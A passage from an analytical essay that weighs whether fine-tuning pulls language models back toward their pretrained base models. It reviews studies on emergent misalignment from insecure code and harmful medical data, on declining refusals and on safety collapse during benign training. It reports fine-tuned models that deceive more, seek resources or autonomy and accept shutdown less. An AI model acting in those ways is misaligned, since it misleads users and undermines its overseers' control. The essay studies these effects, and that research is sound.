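The experiments so far follow a few models through one or two rounds of further training. People have released many derivatives of the same starting models on public sites such as Hugging Face, and others can fine-tune those derivatives again. Any shared shift toward the base model should be easier to see in the average of many derivatives than in a single one, because averaging partly cancels out the effects of different datasets but preserves a shift the derivatives have in common.

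### What each view predicts for many derivatives

A simple model helps to separate the predictions. Let x(t) be the score on some trait after t rounds of fine-tuning, where each person starts from the previous person's model:

x(t+1) = x(t) + λ(b − x(t)) + u + noise

Here b is the base model's score, λ is the fraction of the remaining distance to that score that each round covers, and u is the shift caused by the new data. The noise is unsystematic variation between runs. With a single round and no shift or noise, λ equals the return fraction.

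These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real models. Suppose the starting model scores 90, the base model scores 40, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Each cell gives the mean score over many such chains, with the standard deviation in brackets. The scores are treated as if the scale had no upper or lower limit.

| Rounds | Pull only (λ = 0.1, u = 0) | Steady push only (λ = 0, u = −3.3) | Neither |
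| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85 (5) | 87 (5) | 90 (5) |
| 10 | 57 (11) | 57 (16) | 90 (16) |
| 20 | 46 (11) | 24 (22) | 90 (22) |

After ten rounds the pull and the push have produced the same average fall, so they can't be distinguished by the fall alone. In later rounds, the pull weakens as the model nears its base model's score, whereas a steady push carries the model past it. A quicker test uses a trait on which the base model scores higher than the starting model, because only the pull would raise that score. If both forces act, the chain settles where they balance, at b + u/λ, where b is the base model's score, u is the push per round and λ is the strength of the pull. With λ at 0.1, a push of −2 per round would take the model to 20, compared with the base model's 40.

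On the reversion view, λ is large enough to matter for every trait, whatever the data. On the data-led view, λ is close to zero and u depends on the dataset, as it did when Bhatia and colleagues swapped the labels on their preference data. If so, the values of models derived from the same starting model should move in different directions, and in a chain of derivatives, each dataset should determine the direction of the next change.

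The persona selection view fits the equation less well, because a model that switches characters does not have to change in small steps. The score along a chain might stay roughly the same for several rounds and then jump, with related traits shifting at the same time. Derivatives of one model would tend to cluster around a few profiles.

Most released derivatives are only a round or two from their starting model, where a pull is harder to detect. In the example, one round of pull leaves about 84% of derivatives below the starting model's score, compared with 50% if there is neither pull nor push. The ceiling problem can obscure even this difference. If scores that would exceed 100 instead land the same amount below it, the mean in the last column falls to about 85 after ten rounds, even with no pull or push.

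### Ordinary task training

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (July 2026) studied how training assistants on useful, harmless tasks affects their alignment. They trained copies of four Qwen and Llama assistants, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on either mathematics problems or programming tasks. Before and after training, they measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy, stereotyping and willingness to accept shutdown. Averaging over the two tasks gives one result for each of the 60 combinations of model and measure.

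After supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions, the score rose in 28 of the 60 combinations, fell in 30 and stayed the same in two. Changes ranged from −26 to +18 percentage points, with an average size of 4.96. Elcock and colleagues classify 18 combinations as shifted, 32 as equivalent to the starting model within five points, and 10 as undecided. The largest effects were on safety and on what they call controllability, which covers traits such as accepting correction and seeking power. Factuality was also among the more affected areas. In one of the clearer losses, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics scored 7.4 points lower on following instructions at the first checkpoint and 11.8 points lower at the end.

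An even split between rises and falls isn't strong evidence against a common pull toward the base models, because base models don't score worse than assistants on everything. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, post-training made one model choose misaligned actions slightly more often. If the base models scored higher on about half of these measures, a pull toward them would also produce about as many rises as falls. Elcock and colleagues compare each derivative only with its starting model, so their results can't rule this out. Adding the base models to the comparison would take little work. Developers have released base versions of all four models, and nine of the fifteen aspects rely on the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, which a base model can supply without following instructions.

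Reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with a program checking the answers, moved the scores much less, by 1.53 points on average. Only three of the 60 combinations shifted, all in Llama-3.1-8B, which became better at resisting jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes but hallucinated more. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers, which should cause less rebound according to the analysis by Huang and colleagues. However, the reinforcement learning runs also used lower learning rates, fewer steps and a mild penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

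Elcock and colleagues tested a similar penalty in supervised fine-tuning. The strongest version reduced the average change from 4.68 points to 2.29 on a finer set of 112 measurements from two of the models. The penalty shrank improvements as well as losses, as expected of a method that holds a model near its starting point. Bach and colleagues had found that such a penalty did little to protect refusals, so its strength probably matters.

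Measurements taken during training give another reason not to read too much into a single score. Sycophancy, for instance, sometimes worsened early and then partly recovered, while the model's internal representations kept moving further from those of the starting model. A recovering score therefore doesn't show that the model is returning to its starting state. Different traits also changed at different times, which is weak evidence against the idea that the model switched to one new character, although a single character could show up on some tests sooner than on others.

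### Derivatives that people have released

Training runs designed for a study may differ from what people do in practice. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues downloaded 213 derivatives from Hugging Face, 121 of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B. They mainly aimed to train models to describe how fine-tuning had changed them, so they first had to measure the changes. They gave every derivative 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a judge model scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). They then subtracted the starting model's average score in each category from the derivative's. The paper calls the starting models "base models", but both had already been trained as assistants, and it gives no scores for the pretrained versions.

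In many categories the average derivative was riskier than its starting model. For Qwen, risk rose by a relatively large amount for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. Copyright was the exception, because derivatives of both models responded more safely on average to requests to infringe it. In many categories, derivatives differed from one another by more than the average change.

Values changed little in about half of the combinations of derivative and category. Yoshida and colleagues include a baseline that always predicts the most common label, and its accuracy implies that 44% to 65% of these combinations were "largely unchanged", depending on the test set. This label means that the average score moved by less than 0.08 points.

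This looks like a modest common shift plus larger shifts specific to each dataset. The common shift could be a pull toward the base models. It could also come from the fine-tuning data, since most examples show a model complying and very few show it refusing. Or it could reflect the ceiling problem, since no score can fall below 1 and models that start near 1 have little room to improve. The copyright result would fit this last explanation if the starting models often complied with those requests, which would leave them more room to improve. Without base-model scores, a general fall in safety is consistent with every view in this dispute.

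A researcher could use those scores to estimate λ roughly by comparing, for each category, the derivatives' average shift with the gap between the base model and the starting model. Under reversion, the shifts should be proportional to the gaps. The data-led view gives no reason to expect the two to correlate, except where the same requests happen to be sensitive to both kinds of training.

The sample is also unusual, so its averages are limited evidence about derivatives in general. Seventeen of the 121 Qwen derivatives are snapshots from one group's coding experiments, eleven of them from a single run. Judging by their names, others come from safety research, including one trained to refuse directly, and the Gemma set includes copies trained on the secure and insecure code of Betley and colleagues. A random sample of a few hundred derivatives, with one per training run, would be better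 evidence.

### The same harmful data in many models

Surveys of released derivatives mix many datasets, which makes it hard to distinguish a pull toward pretrained behaviour from the average effect of the data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) instead fine-tuned different models on the same data. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, and a second copy of each on secure code. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

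After fine-tuning on insecure code, only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were clearly less aligned than copies fine-tuned on secure code in both training runs. Three more were clearly less aligned in only one run. Larger models were more susceptible, but this correlation depends heavily on the few models with more than 200 billion parameters. The low rate also depends on the data, since fine-tuning on reckless medical advice made all 12 models trained on it less aligned.

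Judging by their names, all three inconsistent cases are true base models, so they had no post-training to lose. The average gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies was 3.7 points for the DeepSeek assistant and 1.8 for its base model. Loss of post-training could explain the difference between these two gaps, but not the base model's 1.8-point gap. Betley and colleagues had found the opposite in a Qwen coding model, where the base model was more affected, so post-training doesn't always make a model more vulnerable.

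Schreiber and Goldstein nevertheless suggest that emergent misalignment erodes earlier alignment. Their main evidence is that models with higher starting scores fell further after training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 between starting score and change in score. This correlation is easy to misread because the change is calculated from the starting score. If starting and final scores were equally variable and unrelated, the correlation would be about −0.71. They also acknowledge that the starting score did not predict the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies (r = −0.15). Well-aligned models may therefore lose more in any fine-tuning, and insecure code may add a roughly constant amount of harm.

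The results for GPT-4o are more useful for establishing direction, because they include the original model. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Sentence completions | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Ethical choices in text games | 84.6% | 80.8% | 66.9% |
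| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

One derivative was more truthful than the original GPT-4o and the other was less truthful, so at most one of them can have moved toward the pretrained model on this measure. Refusals barely changed, although they would be expected to be among the first behaviours lost if the models were reverting. The heading "Base" in the paper's table refers to the original GPT-4o, not the pretrained model, which OpenAI has not released for others to test.

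On average, the open models had learned 93% of the coding task before the gap in misalignment between the two copies became statistically significant, and in most cases stopping early avoided the misalignment with little loss in task performance. This timing seems to conflict with rebound, which is fastest at the beginning. But the researchers measured a gap between two fine-tuned copies, and that gap would not show any early erosion that affected both equally. Although they chose sentence completion partly so that base models could take the same test, their main analysis does not compare an assistant's derivatives with that assistant's own base model.

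### Varying the dose of harmful data

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) goes further in separating the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 medical questions, varying only the share of subtly harmful answers. One set of test questions tested whether the model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed. Each model answered every test question twice, which showed how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

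The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on this self-interest test, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice. Qwen can reason in writing before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this setting on and off.

| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
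| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning off, the model moved further as the harmful share grew, although the amount of training stayed the same. Training on correct advice alone did not make either model more self-interested. In terms of the equation, the push of the data accounted for nearly all of the change in this trait.

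After training on correct advice, by contrast, Llama refused 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests than before, and Qwen with reasoning off refused 31 points fewer. If fine-tuning generally eroded post-training, it should have damaged both refusals and unselfishness, unless the base models are about as unselfish as the assistants. A simpler explanation is that training on 6,000 helpful answers teaches a model to answer every question but has little to do with seeking power. These comparisons with the original models were not planned, and the refusal test had only 35 requests, so the exact figures are uncertain.

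Kaplan adopts Giordani's view that emergent misalignment is erosion, but the experiments don't test it, because they compare derivatives only with each other and with the original assistants. One result counts against a strong version of the view, in which fine-tuning erases what post-training taught. When three quarters of the training data was harmful, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5, and so little reasoning could hardly have restored what had been erased. Kaplan suggests that reasoning may let the original safety training take effect again, or that the harmful data, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning.

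Changes in internal measurements were less specific to harmful training than changes in behaviour. Training Qwen on correct advice shifted an internal measure of power-seeking about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, yet the correct advice did not make the model behave worse. Harmless training can therefore shift activations a long way along a direction that researchers associate with bad behaviour, which strengthens the case for adding a secure-code control to Giordani's activation experiment.

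### Losing safety with no pull toward pretraining

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety even if nothing draws the model toward its base model. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain how this could happen using the geometry of the parameters. A model has billions of parameters, but they argue that its safety depends mainly on a few directions among them. A small step in one of these directions changes the model's answers to safety prompts a great deal, while a step in most others hardly matters. The Fisher information matrix F records this sensitivity. For a small change in parameters Δθ, the loss on a skill such as refusing harmful requests is roughly

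loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

If fine-tuning moved the parameters in a random direction, it would almost always miss the sensitive ones and do little harm. Springer and colleagues argue that real fine-tuning may begin this way but does not continue so. After a training time t, the distance travelled from the starting parameters θ* is approximately

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t·g + (t²/2)·(∇g)g

where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start. The first term is a straight line, which can run almost at right angles to the sensitive directions. The second term appears because the gradient itself changes as the model moves, and it can bend the path into them. The movement into the sensitive directions then grows with t², and the loss grows with the square of that movement:

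loss ≥ constant × s·γ²·t⁴

Here s is the sharpness of the sensitive directions and γ is the strength of the bending. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16. If the loss grew at the same rate, a loss of 0.01 after 10 steps would become 0.16 after 20 steps and 2.56 after 40, which would look like a sudden collapse. The formula applies only for part of training, because the straight-line term can dominate at the start and the approximation breaks down later.

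The pretrained model does not appear in these equations. Springer and colleagues use the term "base model" for the aligned assistant from which fine-tuning starts. They define the loss as the divergence of the fine-tuned model's answers from the starting model's on safety prompts, so it measures how far the model has moved but not in which direction. They also assume that the starting model is already perfect at each skill, so under their theory any change is damage.

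Two derivatives at the same distance from their starting model can be very different, and either could be nearer to the base model. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, also measure drift as divergence from the starting model and treat the direction of change separately. When they trained all of Qwen3-8B on 300,000 science questions with short answers, drift rose steadily and reasoning deteriorated. Training only selected layers on such data improved the target task while preserving reasoning.

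The experiments by Springer and colleagues support only part of their theory. In two assistants with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, they confirmed that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. They then fine-tuned them on seven datasets and calculated how much each parameter change overlapped with those directions. When they trained all the parameters, the overlap was generally higher for the datasets that did more harm, except for a set of Alpaca examples selected for their resemblance to harmful data. The relationship was unclear when they trained only a small set of added parameters. This is a serious limitation in practice, since every derivative in the August survey used added parameters of this kind.

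Schreiber and Goldstein did not measure the bending, which requires too much computation for models of this size, so the fourth-power law remains untested. They observed that misalignment began late, as the law would predict, but many other learning processes also start slowly.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that alignment makes the safety-related curvature flatter and more stable, whereas Springer and colleagues locate alignment in sharp directions. Benign fine-tuning then sharpens the curvature again in some late layers. The model still represents internally what is harmful, but the connection between that representation and refusal breaks down. The paper also finds that safety can collapse even when no training example's gradient conflicts with it, so the unusual examples that Bach and colleagues filtered out can't be the whole cause.

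On either account, a model can become less safe without becoming more like its base model in other respects. If the base model was safer than the assistant, reversion predicts that neutral fine-tuning would make the assistant safer, but neither of these accounts does.
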